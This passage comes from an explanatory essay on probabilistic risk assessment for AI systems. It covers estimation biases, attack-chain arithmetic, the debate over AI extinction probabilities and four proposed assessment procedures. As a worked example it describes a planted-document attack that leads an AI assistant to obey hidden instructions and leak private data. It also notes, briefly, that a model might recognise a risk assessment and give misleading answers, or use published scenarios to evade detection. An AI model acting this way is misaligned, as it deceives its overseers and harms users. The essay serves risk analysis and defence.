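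*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found this effect among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and the rest had three more diagnoses on their list. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but the same possibilities got a total of 69% on the long list, where they were split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

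A longer list can correct a catch-all category that is too small, but another of their experiments suggests that it can also inflate the total if nothing forces the estimates to add up to 100%. They asked 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for one to ten years, or live longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in published medical studies.

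*Auditor Probability Judgments* describes another experiment, in which staff from large accounting firms judged how likely certain events were at a client company. Splitting one hypothesis into four equivalent ones more than doubled its judged likelihood. *Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when it was split into two. So if an AI risk assessor splits deliberate misuse into ten scenarios and leaves accidents as a single line, misuse will probably look larger for that reason alone.

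A related explanation is that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. They start at 25% each with four categories and at 10% each with ten. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen found this pattern in five studies. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

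Ding and Feldman mostly replicated this effect in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated several earlier experiments with 603 Americans, though the effects were weaker than in the original. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews research plans before anyone collects data, accepted their results in 2025. One way to produce the effect is to vary the wording of a question about next week's weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven.

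Ding and Feldman found no consistent effect on what people chose to do. But Redelmeier and colleagues found an effect when they described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Of the students whose description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose description also mentioned four other diagnoses.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the lower and upper limits people give for a probability also depend on how the possibilities are divided, so giving ranges doesn't avoid the problem.

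### Long chains

Listing more ways for an event to happen tends to raise its estimated probability. Dividing one of those ways into many steps can lower it, because each step multiplies the estimate by a number below one.

Suppose an attack on the software company succeeds only if six things happen. The agent must read the attacker's hidden instructions, follow them and build a secret way in. Then a reviewer must miss it, the monitoring software must miss the intruder, and the intruder must find the payment details. If an analyst gives each step a 70% chance, the attack's chance of success is 0.7^6, or about 12%.

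This is correct only if 70% is the chance of each step *given that all the earlier steps have happened*. An analyst who considers the steps one at a time may overlook what they have in common. For example, half the attackers might be skilled and get through each step 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. Each step considered separately still has a 70% chance, but the chance of getting through all six is (0.9^6 + 0.5^6)/2, or about 27%, because an attacker who has got through five steps is probably skilled and has an 88% chance at the sixth.

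The fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant showed that safety systems may not fail independently. According to Slovic and colleagues, it damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

The 12% also covers only one route to the payment details. An attacker might buy a password from an employee. If that route has four steps with a 60% chance each, it succeeds about 13% of the time. If the two routes are independent and attackers try both, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.88 × 0.87), or about 23%. Likewise, someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one story about an AI catastrophe has estimated only the probability of that story, which may be much lower than the probability of a catastrophe by any route.

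A chain can also give too high a probability. If the analyst forgot a seventh necessary step with a 70% chance, the correct answer for the first route would be 8%. Support theory also suggests that people tend to overestimate the probability of each step they are asked about. So a reviewer can't assume that a long chain gives too low an answer, and has to check for shared causes, other routes and missing steps.

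Jackson and colleagues note that some simple models of cyber risk treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. They discuss Bayesian networks as an alternative, in which the analyst draws arrows between events and states how the probability of each depends on the ones before it. This accounts for shared causes, but the experts have to estimate many more probabilities. For six yes-or-no events that may each depend on all the earlier ones, they would have to estimate 63.

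### How the numbers shape the list

Software sometimes removes scenarios from a list because their estimates are low. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause an accident. Large systems can have too many of these to calculate, so risk analysis programs usually discard those with a probability below some cutoff. *Can We Trust PSA?* (2010; PSA is a nuclear industry name for PRA) examines the standard technique, which combines this shortcut with other approximations. It reports that the technique gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

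In the Reactor Safety Study, the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail was one in a trillion if the failures were independent, and one in a million under the study's other assumption. A program with a cutoff of one in a billion would have dropped this failure from the list at the first estimate but kept it at the second. If an analyst had wrongly assumed independence, the program would have removed the row that might have led a reviewer to notice the mistake.

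People do something similar without software. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by Kates, who found that managers on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. Kates attributed this to their reliance on experience and their inability to imagine floods that had never happened.

News reports can distort a list in the same way. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. An assessor who collects AI incidents from the news will probably get a similarly skewed list.

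Slovic and colleagues also wrote in 1980 that engineers typically didn't calculate the probability that a new dam would fail, even though about one in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam on engineers who had been certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. This fits the worry that people treat a risk without a number as zero, but it doesn't prove that the missing number caused the neglect. The engineers may have been so confident that they saw no reason to calculate a probability.

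The evidence from AI is similarly indirect. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed test for risks that their designers defined beforehand, but the designers may have chosen those risks for their importance and not because they were easy to measure. Lohn notes that AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations in one study, but that experts don't know how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to such advice. An assessor who lists only what somebody has measured would include the models' advice but omit the leaders' response.

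There is better evidence that people don't notice gaps. In the car experiments, removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was. A numerical total may well make an incomplete list look even more complete, since a total has no visible gaps, but those experiments didn't test this.

### Should governments use probabilities of AI extinction?

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are extreme examples of totals for an unknown list of scenarios. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates.

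Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to the people who lose by it. They argue that a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, but that none of these is available for human extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them.

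**Past events.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

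One answer is that some steps towards a catastrophe do have a record. Lohn points out that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, but this helps only with those steps. titotal's blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* argues that a trend calculated from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about this premise, at least for the steps that matter most to them.

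Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. AI forecasters have no comparable data or theory. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this assumption is shaky and has no bearing on loss of control. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers still have few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios, and disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as their probabilities.

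In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable and complements scenario planning. A number can be useful in this way even if no theory supports it, because other people can see what they disagree with. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example seems to support her. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which astonished experts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the difference.

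A forecaster with a good track record on elections may have no skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scores barely penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

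These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because the test compares overall scores and only one forecast in 100 concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. A better test would use only rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore identify a forecaster who habitually says 1% when the true chance is one in a million. But they couldn't show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI, so a weaker form of the premise still holds.

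Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. One such reason, from the car experiments, is that forecasters may give too little weight to routes to catastrophe that nobody has described.

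A more basic objection comes from Bayesian decision theory. A government that rejects a safety rule as too expensive acts as if the chance of disaster were too low to justify the cost, whether or not it states a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that a government can reject the rule because it can't justify any number to the people who would pay. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. This advice is sensible for cheap measures, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive ones. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. People a disaster would harm could also demand a justification for doing nothing.

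Relative estimates avoid some of these difficulties, since an error in a figure that two safeguards share won't change which one appears to prevent more harm. But a government deciding whether to adopt an expensive safeguard at all needs to know roughly how large the risk is. Another reader of the essay pointed out that even comparisons need a baseline of what would happen without the policy. That baseline is unclear for AI because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them.

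In a 2026 brief, Lohn takes a position between the two sides. Lohn agrees that a single probability suits AI catastrophe poorly, but wants governments to ask how strong the evidence is as well, rather than ignore the forecasts. That seems better because, although a survey median is a weak reason for a costly restriction, critics can dispute specific points when a forecast comes with its evidence.

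### Ways to reduce the biases

Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the unpacking effect. They recommend dividing broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Their Stanford experiment supports the first recommendation, because doctors gave more weight to the unnamed diagnoses once someone had named a few of them. The heart attack experiment is a reason to make the estimates add up to 100% when the possibilities are mutually exclusive.

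Another option is to ask about an event and its opposite. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the heart attack patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay and others for his chance of dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. But a question with two possible answers may pull people towards 50%, as in the example of the hottest day, which makes it a poor choice for very rare disasters. Tversky and Koehler found that the unpacking effect was weaker when people judged frequencies, so it may help to ask "in how many of 1,000 companies would this happen?" instead of asking for a probability.

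An assessor can also give different groups of experts different versions of the list. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a judged probability as a mixture of a person's evidence and a starting assumption. In a simplified version, with n categories and a weight w on the evidence:

judged probability = w × (probability from the evidence) + (1 − w) × 1/n

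Suppose one group sees four categories and gives cyberattacks 13%, while a similar group sees the same risks divided into ten categories and gives cyberattacks 7%. Equal shares would be 25% and 10%, so the six-point gap between the answers implies that w, the weight on the evidence, is 0.6. The probability based on the evidence alone is then 5%, lower than either group's answer. This correction assumes that both groups give their evidence the same weight, which an assessor would have to check.

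Using separate groups matters because people remember their earlier answers. *Partition dependence and carryover biases* (2016) reports that the order of the questions, and whether they appear on the same screen, can change the amount of bias. Some bias remained even with a carefully designed questionnaire.

Some proposals for AI give the listing and the estimating to separate teams. This should reduce the bias that estimating introduces into the list, because people who don't have to estimate scenarios have less reason to leave out the ones that are hard to estimate, though none of the experiments above tested this. Separate teams won't stop the list from biasing the estimates, since the students and mechanics worked from a tree somebody else had drawn and still overlooked what was missing. It would therefore be wise to have the estimators add to the list before they give any numbers.

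## Procedures that combine listing and estimation for AI systems

In 2025 and early 2026, researchers proposed four procedures for turning a list of AI risks into numerical estimates. They differ in what the assessor spends the most effort on: searching widely for hazards, studying a few attacks in detail, mapping how the causes of an attack depend on each other, or repeatedly inventing disaster scenarios and estimating their risk.

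### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues give the assessor a taxonomy of an AI system's *aspects*, in four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or using software
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, meaning the access, speed and resources available to the system
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer harm

The categories contain ten groups and about 60 aspects. Quick versions of the procedure cover only the groups, while slower ones go through every aspect. Each time, the assessor imagines one aspect as strong as it could plausibly become, with the others unchanged, and asks what new harm would then be possible.

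The assessor also looks for harm that an AI system could cause by doing something too well, such as manipulating people, or by doing something badly, such as misreading a safety rule. Wisakanto and colleagues think that mixtures of the two are easy to overlook, as when a system plans skilfully but misunderstands the side effects of its plan.

Some versions also cover combinations of aspects. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and 60 aspects make 1,770. For combinations of three or more, the framework's designers recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

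After finding a hazard such as the planted-document attack on an AI assistant, the assessor classifies it. This attack belongs under capabilities, in the group called "agency", because the assistant manages its own store of documents. The assessor then works forwards, asking what could follow from that ability, and arrives at the leak of private data. Working backwards from the leak, the assessor asks what else could have caused it. This may reveal a route that the forward search missed, such as an employee pasting private data into the wrong conversation.

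The assessor then estimates the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that over a year there is a 50% chance that an attacker plants a document, a 40% chance that the assistant then stores it, and a 30% chance that it then obeys the instructions hidden inside. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of all three happening. In practice, a figure like the 30% could come from a red-team exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the assessor should treat such a result as partial evidence and consider how closely the test resembled real use.

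At 6%, or odds of about 1:16, the attack falls into LL-7, the second-highest of nine likelihood bands. The top band, LL-8, covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom band, LL-0, covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The seven bands between them span eleven factors of ten, so some must be wider than a factor of ten.

Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to a global catastrophe, with separate scales for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. The assessor can enter the same scenario at more than one severity, since a leak of a few records, for example, is more likely than a leak of all of them. A fixed table then turns each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The 54 possible pairs share ten levels, so a level alone doesn't show whether a risk is frequent and mild or rare and severe.

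As an optional step, assessors consider how a harm could spread. If 1,000 companies use the same assistant and each has an independent 6% chance of a leak each year, about 60 will have one in a year. If the assistants all read the same website, a single document planted there might reach every company. The expected number of leaks could still be 60, but it would come from a 6% chance of 1,000 leaks at once. That scenario needs its own entry with a higher severity.

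Finally, the workbook produces a report card, which gives each group of aspects the highest risk level of any scenario in it. If the planted document scenario is at level 4 and the other "agency" scenarios are at levels 2 and 3, the group gets a 4. The card also shows the highest level in the whole assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because in an average, many small risks would hide a large one.

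Using the maximum gives twenty scenarios at level 4 the same result as one. Splitting a scenario can also lower the result. If an assessor divides the planted-document attack into ten equally likely variants, each has a 0.6% chance instead of 6%, which may put all ten in a lower band although the danger hasn't changed. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this. A second table in the workbook counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, which lets a reader partly correct for the problem.

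Teams of assessors also use a maximum. They make separate estimates, discuss large differences, and keep the highest estimate that still seems well justified. This guards against complacency, but it also tends to make larger teams report higher risks. If each assessor has an independent 10% chance of making a persuasive overestimate, a team of five has a 41% chance of including at least one.

The calculation leaves out any risk that assessors haven't listed. The hazards in the taxonomy are only examples, and assessors have to add their own and record why they think they have searched each aspect enough. No step adds a catch-all row for unlisted risks, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their framework can't fully deal with unknown unknowns. Because of the maximum rule, omitting a minor scenario usually doesn't change the report card, but omitting the worst one lowers the result without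 any sign of this on the card.

The evidence for the framework is mostly the opinion of people who have reviewed it. Experts from high-risk industries liked that it breaks scenarios into steps and makes assessors write down their assumptions, but they also asked for exercises to train assessors' judgement before an assessment. The workbook was an early test version when the paper came out. In an appendix, the designers rate nine methods of assessing AI on nine criteria. They rate PRA "high" on seven criteria and no other method "high" on more than three. They rate PRA "low" on enforcing objectivity and warn that different assessors may not reproduce the same risk levels.

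### Scenario-based modelling

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI instead model a few scenarios in detail in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks in a companion paper. According to Jackson and colleagues, the analyst first sorts possible attacks by attacker, target and method, and picks representative ones. One might be a criminal gang using stolen passwords to lock a hospital's computers. The analyst then estimates what such attacks cost without AI, mainly from historical data, and how much AI adds to that cost (the *uplift*).

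Barrett and colleagues look for uplift in the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm from a successful attack. This invented example shows how these four factors combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harm per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
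| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $7.2 million |

The expected harm rises sevenfold, although no factor more than doubles, because the factors are multiplied together. Errors in the factors multiply too, so if all four figures in the right-hand column were 25% too high, the $7.2 million would be about 2.4 times the correct value.

Experts estimate the figures for attacks with AI from benchmark results. For cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of computer security tasks. An expert might have to judge how often the gang would get past the hospital's defences with help from a model that solves a certain share of the Cybench tasks. The step from a benchmark score to a probability of harm is therefore a judgement, and Jackson and colleagues note that benchmarks measure performance under simplified conditions, without defenders who adapt. A benchmark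 also stops being informative once most new models solve nearly all of it.

The analyst turns the experts' answers into *beta distributions*, curves that show how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers, a and b, set the shape, and the average is a/(a + b). With a = 2 and b = 8, the average is 20% and the middle 90% of the curve runs from about 4% to 43%. With a = 20 and b = 80, the average is still 20%, but the range narrows to about 14% to 27%, so the curve can show how sure the experts are as well as their average estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation draws from these curves many times and gives a range for the yearly damage.

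The result depends on how the simulation makes the draws. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with the wider of the two curves. If the simulation draws the three probabilities separately, the average chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a model that is better than expected at one step will probably be better at the others. If the three probabilities are always equal, so that one draw decides all of them, the average chance is:

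(2 × 3 × 4)/(10 × 11 × 12) = 1.8%

The expected damage more than doubles, even though the experts' answers are the same in both cases. Touzet and colleagues, whose paper supplies the theory behind this method, criticise existing estimates for overlooking such connections. Jackson and colleagues report the same fault in most current risk models. They give the example of an AI model that is good at writing malicious software and so is probably also good at helping that software escape detection.

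In the cyber study, AI increased the risk across the types of attack that Barrett and colleagues modelled, but for different reasons. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, while in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. These differences matter when choosing safeguards, because a company that expects better attacks needs stronger defences, while one that expects more of the usual attacks may mainly need to handle the volume.

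Experts who understand both cyberattacks and AI are rare and expensive, so both studies also used simulated experts, which are language models that play the part of a specialist. A later study by Quarks and colleagues found that such estimates for cyber risks were consistent with each other and moved in plausible directions, but nobody has yet shown that they are accurate. Other work has found that simulated experts' estimates correlate well with human estimates. This doesn't establish accuracy, because even estimates that were always ten times too high would correlate perfectly with the true values. Ten simulated experts based on one model also provide much less information than ten independent experts, because they share the same training.

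Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. A more capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give misleading answers. They recommend combining simulated experts with human ones, and note that policymakers may distrust a model's estimates even where it forecasts well.

The total from a few scenarios leaves out every attack they don't represent. An analyst could scale a scenario up to stand for its whole class, for example by counting all hospitals instead of one, but that covers only attacks similar to the one described. Touzet and colleagues suggest a different kind of protection for the gravest harms. In all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, regulators combine estimates of probability with *deterministic* requirements, meaning guarantees that certain events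 can't happen. If a developer could prove that a system can't reach the internet, nobody would have to list all the ways it might misuse the connection. But Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that current AI models are too opaque for most such guarantees, and call for research into models whose behaviour people can verify.

### A Bayesian network for setting thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and others start with the decision a government or company has to make. They choose a level of risk that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in releasing a model, and estimate the probability that AI will push the risk past that level. Their Bayesian network includes both defences and attackers' abilities, so the analyst can see how a new safeguard would change the estimate.

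An invented network of three events, drawn as boxes, shows how arrows represent one event's effect on the probability of others. The first event is that a model is strong at offensive programming, which the analyst considers 50% likely. Arrows lead from it to two steps of an attack, writing the malicious software and hiding it from detection. A strong model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, and a weak one 20%.

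| | Chance before any test | Chance after the model succeeds at writing the software |
|---|---|---|
| The model is strong | 50% | 75% |
| It can hide the software | 40% | 50% |

The analyst tested only the writing step, but the result also raised the estimate for the hiding step, because both depend on the model's general strength. If the analyst had treated the steps as independent, the estimate for the hiding step would have stayed at 40%. Because a network links related steps, it is good for updating estimates with new evidence, such as a benchmark result or a report of a real attack.

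The number of extra estimates that a network requires grows fastest when many arrows point to one box. A yes-or-no box with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. No group of experts could answer that many questions carefully, so the analyst has to leave out some arrows or assume simple rules for how the causes combine.

The arrows in an ordinary network also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show how a successful attack leads defenders to improve their systems, which then leads attackers to change their methods. An analyst can approximate this cycle by repeating the whole network for each month, with arrows from one month to the next, but that multiplies the number of estimates again.

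Whether an estimate covers unlisted risks depends on how the analyst words the questions. If experts estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss given strong attackers and weak defences, their answer can include methods of attack that nobody has described, which it can't if they estimate each step of particular attacks. A coarse network may therefore be less likely to miss something than a detailed one. But the car experiments suggest that experts will give too little weight to methods that the question doesn't name. Adding a box for "other causes" would make the gap visible, but the box would be as hard to estimate as any other catch-all category.

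Researchers have used Bayesian networks for decades to diagnose diseases and find faults in machines. That record is stronger evidence for the soundness of the mathematics than for the accuracy of AI risk estimates. A hospital can check a network's diagnoses against thousands of confirmed cases, but analysts have no similar set of AI catastrophes.

### Dark speculation

The other three procedures begin with a way of finding risks and then estimate what it finds. In *Dark Speculation* (December 2025), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors propose that the search should never stop. They sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of their procedure is meant to move something from the last group into the second:

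1. An organisation writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, who have experience in pricing unusual risks, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The organisation combines all the estimates and publishes the total along with the story.
5. It writes another story and begins again.

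The model for this procedure is an American programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning. This is a precedent for only half of the procedure, because the insurers had to estimate their losses but not the probability of the attack, which is harder to estimate for an event that has never happened.

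The total is called the *process-knowable risk estimate*. If λ is the yearly frequency of an event and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the average loss when it happens, the part of the estimate that concerns catastrophes is:

sum of λ × ξ over observed events + sum of λ × ξ over imagined events

The invented software company shows what this includes. Suppose it has already suffered outages from deleted records, which cost an average of $0.1 million a year. It has imagined but not experienced the permanent loss of its records, which adds $0.2 million a year, and the theft of payment details, which adds $0.3 million. Suppose also that events nobody has imagined actually cost $1 million a year.

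| | Observed | Imagined | Unimagined | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who speculates | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | – | $0.6 million |
| Analyst who notices half of the imagined risk | $0.1 million | $0.25 million | – | $0.35 million |
| True expected loss | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.6 million |

*Dark Speculation* proves that the second analyst's estimate is lower than the first's by the part of the imagined risk that the second analyst overlooks, which is $0.25 million here. The proof is correct, but it only compares the two estimates with each other. The first analyst still underestimates the true risk by $1 million.

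The comparison also assumes that the analyst who doesn't speculate can't have a better estimate of the imagined events. Suppose the underwriters panic and put the theft at $3 million a year instead of $0.3 million. The speculating analyst's total rises to $3.3 million, about twice the true figure. The other analyst, who still counts half of what the underwriters say, gets $1.7 million, which is close to the true figure. The formula would still give the second analyst a "bias" of $1.6 million. Carpenter and colleagues later write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but this example shows that the estimates also have to be reasonable.

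They discuss the danger of panic and propose keeping the writers apart from the underwriters, so that sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. This fits the evidence that vivid descriptions make events seem more likely, but it works only if the underwriters are sceptical, which is an assumption of the model.

Adding up the risks from different stories is also difficult, because no event may count twice. "Hackers steal payment details" and "foreign hackers steal payment details" overlap, so adding their costs would overstate the risk. Very specific stories avoid this overlap, but adding them up can understate the risk. The story about a bomb on a corner in Atlanta, for example, doesn't cover a bomb one street away or a day later. If underwriters price exactly what they read, almost every story will have a probability near zero, and even thousands of them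 will add up to very little. Underwriters could instead price everything similar to the story, but then they would have to decide where one kind of event ends and the next begins.

The paper's formulas add the rounds of speculation about a single risk in one place and average them in another. It is right to add them if each round describes a separate event, and to average them if each is another attempt to estimate the same event. The choice matters because, after ten rounds, the sum is ten times the average.

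One of the formulas for uncertainty also contains an error. The model treats catastrophes as a *compound Poisson process*, in which independent events arrive at a constant average rate and each causes a random loss. If σ² is the variance of the loss from one event, the variance of the total loss in a year is:

λσ² + λξ²

The first term comes from not knowing how large each loss will be, and the second from not knowing how many there will be. The paper's first formula for the variance of the estimated yearly loss has ξ where it should have ξ². For the theft of payment details, with a frequency of 0.01 and a fixed loss of $30 million, the correct standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $3 million for one year. The faulty formula gives about $548,000 if the analyst works in millions of dollars and $548 if the analyst works in dollars, but the answer shouldn't depend on the unit.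 Later formulas in the paper have the square, so this is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the result about the two analysts.

In a footnote, the paper warns that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they haven't imagined, while those who never speculate might assume that the unknown risk is very large. This is a serious objection to the whole procedure, because after 100 rounds an organisation would have a long list of catastrophes with estimates and an official total, and its staff might find it hard to believe that the largest risk was still missing.

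Carpenter and colleagues propose that an organisation keep writing stories until the expected benefit of another no longer exceeds the effort of writing it. The benefit includes better estimates and ideas for prevention, since a story can reveal a moment when someone could have stopped the disaster. But they acknowledge that this benefit depends heavily on the next catastrophe that nobody has thought of yet, which the organisation doesn't know.

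Publishing the stories could also help attackers, or let an AI system that is trying to avoid detection choose an action that no story describes. The paper suggests keeping some stories secret, although this would make them harder for others to check.

So far, only mathematics and the terrorism exercise support dark speculation. Its inventors say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

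### Comparing the four

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts that addressed the weaknesses these procedures share. It focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Some of the report's authors had themselves worked on PRA for AI, scenario-based modelling and the Bayesian network, which makes their doubts more persuasive.

| Procedure | Source of the list | Result | Unlisted risks | Support so far |
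|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | About 60 aspects of the system | Highest risk level in each group | Left out | Expert reviews and early user tests |
| Scenario-based modelling | Selected combinations of attacker, target and method | A range for yearly damage | Left out, unless they resemble a listed scenario | An application to cyberattacks |
| Bayesian network | Causes that could push risk past a threshold | Probability of passing the threshold | Included only if the experts allow for them | The method's record in other fields |
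| Dark speculation | Repeated rounds of storytelling | Expected yearly loss | Left out by definition | Proofs and an insurance exercise |

Participants at the workshop thought many current methods in effect give a lower limit on the risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. They knew of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyberattacks, where researchers have good catalogues of attack methods.

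A lower limit on expected losses can justify action, but it can't show that the risk is acceptable. If a government won't accept expected losses above $1 billion a year and the listed scenarios already add up to $2 billion, it can act without completing the list. If they add up to $0.5 billion, the true total could still be above the threshold. Concluding that losses exceed the threshold also requires sound estimates for the listed scenarios, since an exaggerated estimate could push the calculated lower limit above the true total.

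Participants doubted that complicated models are worth the effort when data are poor. Five parameters form ten pairs that may be connected, and ten parameters form 45. Modeling each connection requires additional uncertain estimates, so the result may be less reliable than a simpler model's. This objection applies to large Bayesian networks and very long attack chains. It applies less to PRA for AI, which uses broad bands, but that framework is also less useful for deciding which step of an attack to block.

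Many participants expected the field to need several models. A model that a regulator can use to check whether a risk has passed a threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best. Two models might also give estimates of yearly damage that differ by a factor of ten but still rank three safeguards in the same order, which would be enough to choose a safeguard.

Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasters, who combine models and give more weight to those with better predictive skill. Weather forecasters can check that skill every day, but AI assessors would have to choose the weights largely by judgement. Agreement between the assessors' models would also be weak evidence of accuracy if the models all relied on the same experts and left out the same scenarios.

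**Validation.** An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Workshop participants therefore discussed weaker checks, such as *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst changes each number to see how much the result moves. Analysts can then spend less time estimating the numbers that hardly affect the result. But a sensitivity analysis can't reveal a scenario that is missing from the model.

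Experiments can test parts of a risk model. Researchers already give some novice hackers access to an AI model and compare their success on a task with that of novices who don't have it. An assessor could record the risk model's prediction before seeing the result. Suppose it predicts that AI raises the chance of completing a step from 10% to 20%. In a trial with 50 people in each group, we would expect five successes without AI and ten with it. Even if the prediction were exactly right, about one trial in ten would show no benefit from AI by chance. Such tests therefore need large groups, especially for difficult steps where few people succeed.

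**Backtesting.** Where attacks have already happened, an analyst can run a risk model on past years and compare its output with the recorded losses. Participants warned that sources often disagree widely about how much damage an attack caused. The spread of AI into ordinary cyberattacks also makes it harder to establish the baseline that scenario-based modelling needs. Participants wanted analysts to record the assumption behind every number and to revise the model both on fixed dates and when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model.

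A backtest that compares only total losses can miss gaps in the list of risks. Suppose a model predicts $10 million of losses for a past year and the actual losses were $10 million. If $4 million of that came from a kind of attack that wasn't on the list, the model overestimated losses from the listed attacks by two-thirds, and this error offset the omission. The analyst would discover this only by matching every recorded loss to a scenario and counting those without a match.

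## Deciding when the list is incomplete and the estimates are uncertain

Developers and regulators have to decide whether to train or release an AI model long before anyone can check a risk model this thoroughly. Engineers in older industries also work with partial lists and rough estimates, and one of their tools is a numerical limit on the calculated risk.

### What a numerical limit counts

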